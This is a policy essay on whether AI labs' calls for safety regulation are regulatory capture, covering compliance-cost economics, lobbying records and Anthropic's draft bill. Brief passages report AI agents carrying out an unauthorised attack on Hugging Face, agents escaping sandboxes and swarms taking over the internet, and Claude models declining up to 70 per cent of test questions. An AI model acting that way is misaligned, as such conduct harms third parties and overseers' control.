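The formula covers costs that rise with every unit sold. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on such costs. A yearly safety audit costs a lab the same whether it has a thousand customers or a million, so it gives a small lab no reason to charge the next customer more. It can still make a small lab unprofitable or deter founders from starting one.

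Suppose a law costs every AI developer $10 million a year for audits, risk assessments and the staff to handle them. That is 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 20 per cent for one with revenue of $50 million. If the smaller company had been making a profit of $5 million a year, it would now lose $5 million. Sacks had this effect in mind when he objected to Amodei's plan, and Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, made the same argument to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

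Lawmakers can reverse the effect by exempting small companies. The table shows the same $10 million as a share of revenue under a law that covers all companies and under one that exempts those with revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Law covers everyone | Law exempts companies below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
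| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Under the second law, the largest company pays $10 million that the smallest does not. A lab that supports the exemption gives up the advantage its critics accuse it of seeking, at least over very small competitors. But the exemption may result more from politics than from the lab's generosity. Stigler noticed that small companies have more influence over regulation than their sales would give them in the market. When the government distributed oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed, and the largest received 3.8 per cent.

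A threshold can also discourage mid-sized companies from growing. A developer with revenue of $490 million and a profit margin of 10 per cent would owe $10 million as soon as it passed $500 million. It would need about $100 million of extra revenue to earn that back, so it might decide to stay below the threshold. Companies of this size are among the most likely to challenge the leaders. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by phasing in the duties.

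They could also draw the line by the computing power used in training or by what the model can do. A threshold based on computing power might exempt a small company that built an excellent model with little of it, but one based on capability would not. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, says Mistral trained its latest model with a fraction of the computing power that some competitors used, according to ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026).

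Some burdens, such as delays, are not fixed costs. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article sympathetic to Sacks, recounts that in August 2026 he objected to a proposed body that would test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and said that the queue would slow American companies and hand the race to China, and that the result would be "pure regulatory capture". These complaints are in tension, because a queue for the most capable models would delay the frontier labs more than anyone, and a month's delay costs a company with billions in sales far more than a start-up. The queue would entrench the leaders only if small developers had to wait too.

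### The accusation from 2023 to 2026

Altman gave the critics their first large target in May 2023, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that he favoured a new agency to license the most capable AI models, with the power to withdraw a licence from a developer that broke safety standards. He added that the system should not hold back smaller companies and open-source developers. A licence would still control entry to the industry, and Stigler thought every industry with enough political power would seek such control.

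In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story to AI, with sincere believers in AI danger as the Baptists and chief executives who would profit from regulation as the bootleggers. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, said some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. Altman said he wanted to regulate only models above a capability threshold and to leave start-ups and open-source developers alone.

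The dispute resumed in October 2025 over an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes Clark's description of AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, responded that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held it "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks was accusing Anthropic more of exaggerating risks than of inventing them. On a podcast that May, he had called loss of control and widespread job losses "legitimate things to worry about", but said there was no evidence for the level of alarm.

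Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a rebuttal. Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and early OpenAI backer, also defended Anthropic, Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

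Amodei's best commercial point was that Anthropic would be foolish to harm start-ups because they are among its most important customers. That is true of a start-up that builds a legal research tool on Claude, but not of one that trains a model to replace Claude. A law that burdened only model developers would spare Anthropic's customers and burden its competitors. Amodei therefore answered Sacks's complaint about start-ups in general, but not the narrower complaint that rules could hurt start-ups that compete with Anthropic.

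Amodei's call for a slower pace in September 2026 revived the accusation. Sacks wrote that if the labs thought their unreleased models were too dangerous, they should slow down without asking for regulation first. "If you don't, we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", he warned in a post quoted in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. Altman welcomed federal safety rules but agreed that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

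Foreign competitors and critics also questioned the labs' motives. In October Mistral's Mensch told French radio that the main risk was concentration, with two or three companies controlling a technology that could produce much of the world's growth. He also said that large companies may have reasons to stress the dangers. Raphael Auphan, chief operating officer of the Swiss privacy company Proton, thought the labs' campaign was "totally self-serving" and believed they wanted to keep people dependent on their services, The Indian Express reported.

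Chinese official media added a national motive. China Daily described Anthropic's proposal to slow AI development as "a response to Chinese competition" that was meant to slow China, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) said the motive was "maintaining market dominance" and cited both Stigler and Sacks in support. It reported that Sacks had called the proposal regulatory capture, but left out that he had made this conditional on the labs refusing to slow down by themselves.

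### From the labs' interests to the truth of their warnings

Critics usually mean more than that the labs have a conflict of interest. Their full argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The labs would gain from the rules they ask for.
2. They know that they would gain.
3. The gain explains why they ask.
4. The public should therefore discount their warnings.

Whether the labs would gain depends on how lawmakers write the rule, as the compliance example shows, and on whom it reaches. The frontier labs compete mostly with each other, and a cost of 0.02 per cent of revenue does not change their relative positions. Their cheaper competitors are often Chinese developers of open-weight models. An American audit requirement might not apply to those developers, in which case it would not raise their costs or let the labs charge more. Restrictions on the use of Chinese models would help the labs much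 more. When reports of such restrictions surfaced, nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies publicly opposed the idea, according to Global Times.

The leading labs presumably know that safety rules could benefit them commercially. They employ economists and lawyers who can do the calculations above, and Amodei has written about how to slow down without losing commercial advantage. But this knowledge doesn't show that they support the rules for that reason. A surgeon also knows she will be paid for an operation, and patients don't conclude that she recommended it for the fee, though they may reasonably ask for a second opinion.

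The claim that profit explains the warnings is harder to prove. Global Times points to Anthropic's conduct. When Amodei published his essay, Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest share sale in history, and it had committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud over ten years and tens of billions to other suppliers. A company expecting to slow down sharply would have less use for so many chips, although it would still need them to serve customers.

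Other evidence counts against the critics. Altman called superhuman AI a grave threat to humanity in early 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI and had an AI business to protect. OpenAI has since postponed its share sale because of concerns about AI safety, according to Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA*. Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model also partly meets Sacks's test, though the delay is a small sacrifice for a company of its size. Sacks himself offered an explanation other than capture. He argued that the labs face enormous liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers want reliable models, so after the attack on Hugging Face it was "simply good business" to give up some power for predictability. If he is right, the labs are acting out of self-interest, but of a kind that markets and liability law are supposed to encourage.

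The main mistake is in the last step, which rejects the labs' warnings because of their motives. Rejecting a claim because of who makes it or why is the genetic fallacy. Motives do matter when we have to take somebody's word, and we can calculate how much. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous. She believes that a lab would certainly warn the public if it were, and that there is a 50 per cent chance the lab would warn the public even if it weren't, because warnings are good for business. After a warning, she should raise her estimate to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18 per cent. If she believes the lab would have issued the warning either way, she should stay at 10 per cent. However cynical she is about the lab, she has no reason to go below 10 per cent unless she thinks that labs are more likely to warn when there is no danger.

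She can also look for evidence that does not depend on the labs' word. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems in July, before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The episode also reflected badly on OpenAI.

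Some people who warn about AI's risks have little to gain from doing so, or have given something up. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about the risks. That year he and Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with them, thinks such fears are misplaced, but he worked for Meta at the time, so he was no more disinterested than the labs he criticised. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that the AI race could threaten humanity by the end of the decade, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so quitting cost him money.

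Several of the labs' opponents also accept that some of the danger is real, even though it would be convenient for them to say the labs had made it all up. Mistral's statement against the incumbents acknowledged that careless deployment of AI agents had already had serious consequences. Nick Rowley, the subscribers' lead lawyer, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety. China Daily, in the same article that attacked Amodei's motives, called for China and the United States to cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone.

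Mensch and Amodei disagree about what the incidents mean. Mensch attributes the agents' recent misbehaviour to poor design and supervision, and says AI is still software that its operators can switch off. The attack on Hugging Face fits his account and Amodei's equally well. It is strong evidence that agents can already do unauthorised damage, but much weaker evidence that they will escape human control within a few years.

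A reader who distrusts the labs has more reason to suspect the remedies they propose than the warnings they give. Outsiders can test whether an agent breaks out of its sandbox, the closed environment a lab runs it in, but it is much harder for them to find out why a lab prefers one form of audit to another. Even if a lab is right that its agents are dangerous, it may favour the law that its smaller competitors could least afford over others that would also reduce the danger.

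## What does the labs' lobbying record show?

The bills a lab supports or opposes can show what kind of safety rule it wants. A lab that wanted to keep newcomers out would favour laws that burden small developers, and would have little reason to ask for exemptions for them. If it mainly wanted to avoid limits on itself, it would favour mild laws and resist any power to block its model releases. Lobbying for either kind of law is legal because of petitioning immunity.

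### Positions on six laws and proposals

The table gives each company's public position on the main rules for advanced AI since 2024. A dash marks a position that is unclear.

| Law or proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed, with reservations | Refused | Signed the safety chapter only |
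| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Musk supported it |
| Federal ban on state AI laws (2025, failed) | Opposed | Had asked for relief from state laws | Lobbied for it, according to the Financial Times | Lobbied for it, according to the Financial Times | — |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed | Sought changes | — | Called it a positive step after it became law | — |
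| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Criticised an early version, supported the final one | Supported the final version | — | — | — |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Supported | — | — | — | — |

Europe's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to the rule critics of the labs describe. Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it. If training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic, the company must normally also test the model for serious risks and report incidents. These duties do not depend on revenue, so a start-up with one very large model has broadly the same duties as Google. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that the European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

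The leading labs did not campaign for the European law. In 2022 OpenAI urged European officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk, Time magazine later reported. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, about a week after he asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. He then took the remark back. Mistral, which now accuses larger companies of using regulation against their competitors, lobbied to soften the same rules. Companies can voluntarily sign the code of practice in the table to show that they comply with the Act. Mistral signed it, while Meta, one of the largest companies in the dispute, refused. If large companies were using the rules against small developers, one would expect Meta to sign and Mistral to refuse.

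In California, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Musk, who owned xAI, supported it. Anthropic asked for changes. Lawmakers then dropped a proposed state agency from the bill and limited the attorney general's power to sue a careless developer before any harm had occurred, as Anthropic had wanted. Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

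Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. That limit spared start-ups, but Newsom argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

The next year, Republicans in Congress proposed to block states from regulating AI for ten years. This would have helped any company that wanted to avoid regulation, including the leading labs. OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws that March, and the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging the Senate to pass the ban. Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" in a newspaper article, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He objected that it would stop states from acting while there was still no national policy, and he proposed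 a federal transparency law instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. The technology industry welcomed the order, which has since stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

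Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement. It requires the largest developers to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A California Assembly analysis listed the state's Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups as opposed unless lawmakers amended the bill. According to Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, OpenAI warned that California might create the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to a 1970 state environmental law that opponents of new housing have used to delay projects through lawsuits. KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to support the bill. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it would prefer federal rules but that AI would not wait for "consensus in Washington". Newsom signed the bill the month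 Anthropic endorsed it.

Anthropic's record on New York's RAISE Act is less consistent. When the state legislature passed the first version in June 2025, Jack Clark publicly criticised its definition of a safety incident as too broad and its 72-hour reporting deadline as too short. He also said that multi-million-dollar fines for technical violations were a real risk to smaller companies, though that version covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training. Sacks soon made a similar argument against Anthropic. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a milder version in December. Anthropic now lists the RAISE Act among the measures it "advocated for", along with SB 53, Illinois' SB 315 and the European code, although that description fits its later position on the act better than its initial one.

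### Whom the state laws cover

SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the Assembly's analysis, lawmakers first set the threshold at $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. Axios (2025) reported that Anthropic had suggested $100 million as an example in its own transparency proposal, two months before it endorsed the bill. TensorFeed (2026), a small technology site, estimates that the final law applies to five to eight companies.

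Amodei noted in 2025 that Anthropic already published how it tested its models and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies. The law therefore mainly required these three labs to continue what they were already doing, and any extra burden fell on large competitors that disclosed less. One could call this raising rivals' costs, though the rivals were companies such as Meta and xAI rather than start-ups. Amodei gave a different reason for making disclosure compulsory, saying that companies might become less willing to disclose as their models grew more powerful.

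The penalties are small too. A violation of SB 53 costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company just above the threshold and 0.002 per cent for one with $50 billion. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for the larger company. A developer that weighed only the fines might choose to break the Californian law occasionally, but would be more reluctant to break the European one.

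Anthropic now tells states that such laws are no longer enough. Cesar Fernandez, who leads its state and local government relations, told WIRED that self-reporting was not a sufficient safeguard for the most powerful systems. He defended the $500 million threshold by saying it was hard to imagine a start-up reaching it.

### Anthropic's draft for Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal law that would have stopped states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The legal think tank LawAI called the draft the best federal attempt so far, but said Congress should not pass it without stronger federal powers and a narrower override of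 state laws. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July.

Anthropic (2026) had published its own proposals, the Advanced AI Framework, also in June. Politico reported on 16 October that the company had turned them into a draft bill and was showing it privately to members of Congress. The draft soon drew more anger from safety advocates than from Anthropic's usual opponents. Many of the advocates complained that it was weaker than both the framework and the FRONTIER Act.

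| | Anthropic's framework (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft bill (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate the labs | Published standards, possibly licences | Evaluators who meet standards or hold licences | Evaluators who register and certify themselves |
| Who pays the evaluators | Preferably the government or a common fund | Not compared here | The lab may, if the fee does not depend on the result |
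| Who can stop a model | Several options, including an agency or a court | An agency with stronger emergency powers | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Later changes to the rules | An agency reviews the scope every year and can update guidance | Broad power to write new rules | Almost no such power |
| State laws | Congress may override them only with a federal law at least as strong | Overrides state laws on frontier AI | Overrides them, and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |

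The framework covers a company only if it develops models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. Sacks attacked the compute threshold on 17 October, writing that the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). After Amodei's November essay, he added that leading models now take about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that the compliance costs would favour richer labs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

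Sacks is right that a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP is no longer at the frontier. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a developer rents these chips for $2 an hour and uses 40 per cent of their peak speed, a run of that size takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. Many start-ups can raise that much, and the price will fall as chips improve. But the framework's financial test exempts them until they earn $500 million or spend $1 billion. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill as a version of the framework, so the same exemption would apply if the bill keeps that test.

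The spending test could still apply to a challenger to the leading labs. A new company with no sales might raise several billion dollars to build a frontier model, and the test would cover it once it spent $1 billion in a year. Compliance costs of $10 million would be 1 per cent of its research budget, a nuisance but hardly a barrier for a company that can raise billions. The framework also calls for developers to report attempts to copy their models through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. This proposal could hinder cheaper competitors more directly than any of the others, depending on what the government did with the reports.

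#### Stopping a dangerous model

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge in Washington, DC, to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

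The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, as Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The judge would also have to consider the harm that a halt would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

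Anthropic's draft takes its figures of 50 people and $1 billion from SB 53, a Californian law, but uses them for a different purpose. In SB 53 they help to define the catastrophic risks that a company must assess and disclose, so setting them high spares companies paperwork about small accidents. In the draft they determine when the government may step in, so a model that seemed likely to kill 40 people could stay in use. The draft also requires the risk to be imminent, while SB 53 requires only that it be foreseeable and material.

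The word "imminent" also fits badly with Amodei's own fear that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. If the Commerce Department brought a judge convincing evidence that a particular model would do this in eight months, the developer's lawyers might still persuade the judge that the harm was not imminent.

The draft's halting power depends on the risk of harm, not on harm already done. A judge could therefore stop a model after a small incident if the incident showed that a disaster was close, but the government would have to prove the connection, probably with evidence from inside the lab. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, overstates the problem when he argues that an incident like the attack on Hugging Face would not trigger the power because the attack did not cause enough harm.

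#### Evaluators paid by the labs

Much of that evidence would come from outside evaluators, who would examine each lab periodically and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The labs could choose and pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects the evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Suppose that, of two evaluators authorized to sign the report, one needs six weeks and charges $3 million, while the other needs ten days and charges $500,000. A lab with a launch next month will be tempted by the quicker one, even if neither fee depends on the result. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities.

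Anthropic knew about this danger, which its framework calls "evaluator shopping". It suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign them to labs at random, and that the industry pay them through a common fund. The draft's reported terms include none of these safeguards. Two California bills took other approaches. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, as introduced, would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, in its original form, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some legal protection. That protection could favour companies that can afford certification, so a rule on auditors can strengthen oversight and still help incumbents.

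#### Overriding the states

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would override state rules on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but not laws on child safety or civil rights. It would displace much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, two of which Anthropic had helped to pass. In June, the company had opposed any override without a federal law "at least as strong as the framework", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued that the draft did not meet that standard because it was weaker than the framework and, in some respects, than existing state laws.

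Calvin's most serious objection is that the draft would also prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Today a state court can in principle order a company to stop a dangerous activity. If the states lost that power and the federal government gained one that was hard to use, stopping a dangerous model could become harder than it is now.

Such an override would help the largest companies most, because the state laws put their main duties on them. A small developer that SB 53 already exempts would gain little unless states were about to pass laws that burdened it too.

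#### Anthropic's defence

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics on 18 October in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft translated the framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He compared the override to federal law on nuclear safety and medical devices, and said the draft preserved state liability law. He also noted that the draft would let a court halt a lab's internal use of a model, which most earlier proposals ignored. Anthropic's critics agree that this provision is an improvement.

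He also conceded that the wording of the override was "not precise enough" and promised to give states a role in setting standards for evaluators. He said Anthropic would reconsider the thresholds and was looking for ways to prevent evaluator shopping. He accepted that the bar for halting a model must not be so high that nobody can use the power, but he defended the need for a court to guard against abuse.

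Anthropic has reason to fear that a president would abuse emergency powers over AI. In February 2026 the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon, and in June the government made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks that even someone who takes safety seriously might weaken the emergency powers in these circumstances, because a president could use them against a lab he disliked. Bullock called Anthropic's draft "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and more than other frontier labs had offered, but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

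*Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026), a Russian trade-press article, reported that Wiener thought the draft bill protected the public too little and Sacks thought it regulated too many companies. Criticism from both sides does not necessarily make the bill a fair compromise, because they were criticising different parts of it. The draft could cover too many developers and still do too little to control the most dangerous ones. Sacks's earlier complaint that models would wait in a queue for government approval fits this draft poorly, because a developer could release a model without approval unless a court had stopped it.

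OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026. The call commits it to less than a bill would, because the dispute over Anthropic's draft was about details such as who appoints the evaluators and what a judge must consider. A single federal law could give OpenAI both the safety rules it now supports and the relief from state laws it asked for in 2025.

### Lobbying and campaign money

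Anthropic still spends little on lobbying compared with its largest competitors. Meta reported spending more than $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million. Anthropic's spending has grown quickly from $720,000 in 2024, and it spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Some of its lobbying is unrelated to safety, including at least $90,000 spent in California over the past year to promote policies favourable to data centres.

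Election spending is much larger, and the industry's money is on both sides. Leading the Future, a political committee founded in August 2025, opposes strict state regulation and wants a single national framework. It reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its main funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who donated personally with his wife, and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen accused the labs of seeking regulatory capture in 2023. The committee's first target was Bores, who was running for Congress. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI as well as in Mistral and many start-ups, so its opposition to regulation protects some leading companies along with their challengers.

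Public First Action supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safety rules. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, lead it. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. That was more than six times what Anthropic had spent on federal lobbying the year before, and about a sixth of what Leading the Future said it had raised.

The journalist Teddy Schleifer reported in the autumn of 2026 that Meta had put $65 million into its own political effort, mostly aimed at state elections, and then taken back $25 million. The remaining $40 million was still twice Anthropic's donation. Far more industry money has gone to the opponents of strict rules than to their supporters, which makes it hard to believe that the leading companies are running one joint campaign for regulation.

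### Which kind of capture the record supports

The bills give little support to the simplest version of the capture charge, that the labs want rules only large companies can afford. The American laws that Anthropic supported mainly burden a handful of very large developers, and Anthropic itself proposed revenue thresholds. A lab that wanted to burden newcomers could have asked for a lower threshold or none. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 even though it spared start-ups.

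Since 2024 Anthropic has generally supported disclosure duties and resisted government power to intervene before harm occurs. It asked lawmakers to limit that power in SB 1047, it argued in 2025 that "rigid government-imposed standards" would quickly become outdated, and its 2026 draft would have made a halt difficult while removing state laws. Such regulation would not keep competitors out, so a more fitting charge is that it would give the public some assurance that someone was supervising the labs while letting the labs choose their supervisors.

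Fear of a hostile president explains part of this, but not the changes Anthropic sought in 2024, before Trump returned to office. Anthropic may have had a defensible reason then, since methods for testing AI models were new and regulators could easily have written bad rules. The June 2026 framework went further than the draft and would have allowed an agency to ban further releases by a lab that broke the rules, so someone at Anthropic evidently thought stronger powers were acceptable. The company may have weakened the draft because it expected Congress to reject anything stronger, or because its commercial interests prevailed.

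Anthropic's response to the next round of bills could settle some of this. Bullock expects those bills to be better and more ambitious than Anthropic's draft. If Anthropic supported a law with licensed evaluators and a halting power that officials could use in time, it would be accepting a burden that critics say it has avoided. If it opposed such a law, and the law also left a role for the states, fear of one administration would be a less convincing explanation.

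## What have the labs done together on safety?

The cartel accusation depends on whether the labs have made agreements with each other, and their lobbying cannot show whether they have. Since 2023 they have shared information about dangers, tested each other's models and made similar promises at the same time. In 2026 their leaders also began to discuss the pace of development.

### Promises and shared warnings

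In May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a statement on extinction risk from AI, as did Hinton and Bengio, TIME reported. The statement called reducing that risk a global priority but did not commit the signatories to any action.

The labs made their first promises in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI committed at the White House to test new models for dangers before release, protect the trained parameters from theft, and share information about risks with governments and other companies. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, joined in September, according to a White House fact sheet copied on Longterm Wiki. Each company made the same commitments to the government and could carry out most of them alone. But they also promised to create or join a forum for developing shared safety standards, which required them to work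 together.

Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on safety research and common practices for the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Only companies that build such models can be members. That condition is natural for a body concerned with frontier risks, but it excludes most start-ups, so the largest companies in the industry meet regularly without their smaller competitors. The forum publishes guidance on testing and safety plans, and its founders helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside research.

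In 2025 the forum's members signed an agreement to exchange information about flaws in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. If one lab finds a series of prompts that makes its model explain how to build a weapon, it can warn the others, whose models may have the same weakness. Such a warning may help a competitor release a safe product sooner. Information about capabilities is more commercially sensitive, because a lab that describes what its unreleased model can do also reveals what it will soon sell. Labs have since shared data on attempts to copy their models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected companies a restricted model for finding security holes.

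In May 2024, sixteen companies made promises at a summit in Seoul that came closer to the question of pace. Each agreed to publish a safety plan, set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below them. The signatories included OpenAI, Google and xAI, but also Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, so this was hardly a private arrangement among the American leaders. Each company set its own thresholds, and its duty to stop did not depend on whether others had stopped. When the next summit closed in Paris in February 2025, Anthropic welcomed companies' earlier commitments to follow safety plans but said that governments needed to enforce the plans' transparency.

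### Tests of each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results on 27 August. Each relaxed some of its safeguards so that the other's researchers could see how the models themselves behaved. In one of OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, but that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall.

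A customer could use these results to choose between the two companies, and cartel members don't usually publish such information about each other. The labs also tested only models already on sale, so neither learned much about the other's next product. They remained wary competitors, and that August, according to WIRED, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. It accused OpenAI's staff of breaking terms that barred customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

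Other tests involve the government instead of a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let a US government institute examine their models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar arrangements in May 2026 with its successor, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). A lab can give the government an unreleased model without revealing anything to its competitors.

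### From an option to slow down to a plan

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to slow its development if other leading labs verifiably did the same, though it did not promise to. The condition is hard to meet. Two labs might both prefer a slow race to a fast one, while each fears being the only one to slow down. If neither can see what the other is training, neither has much reason to rely on the other's promise to slow down. An inspector whom both trusted could help by checking what each lab is training.

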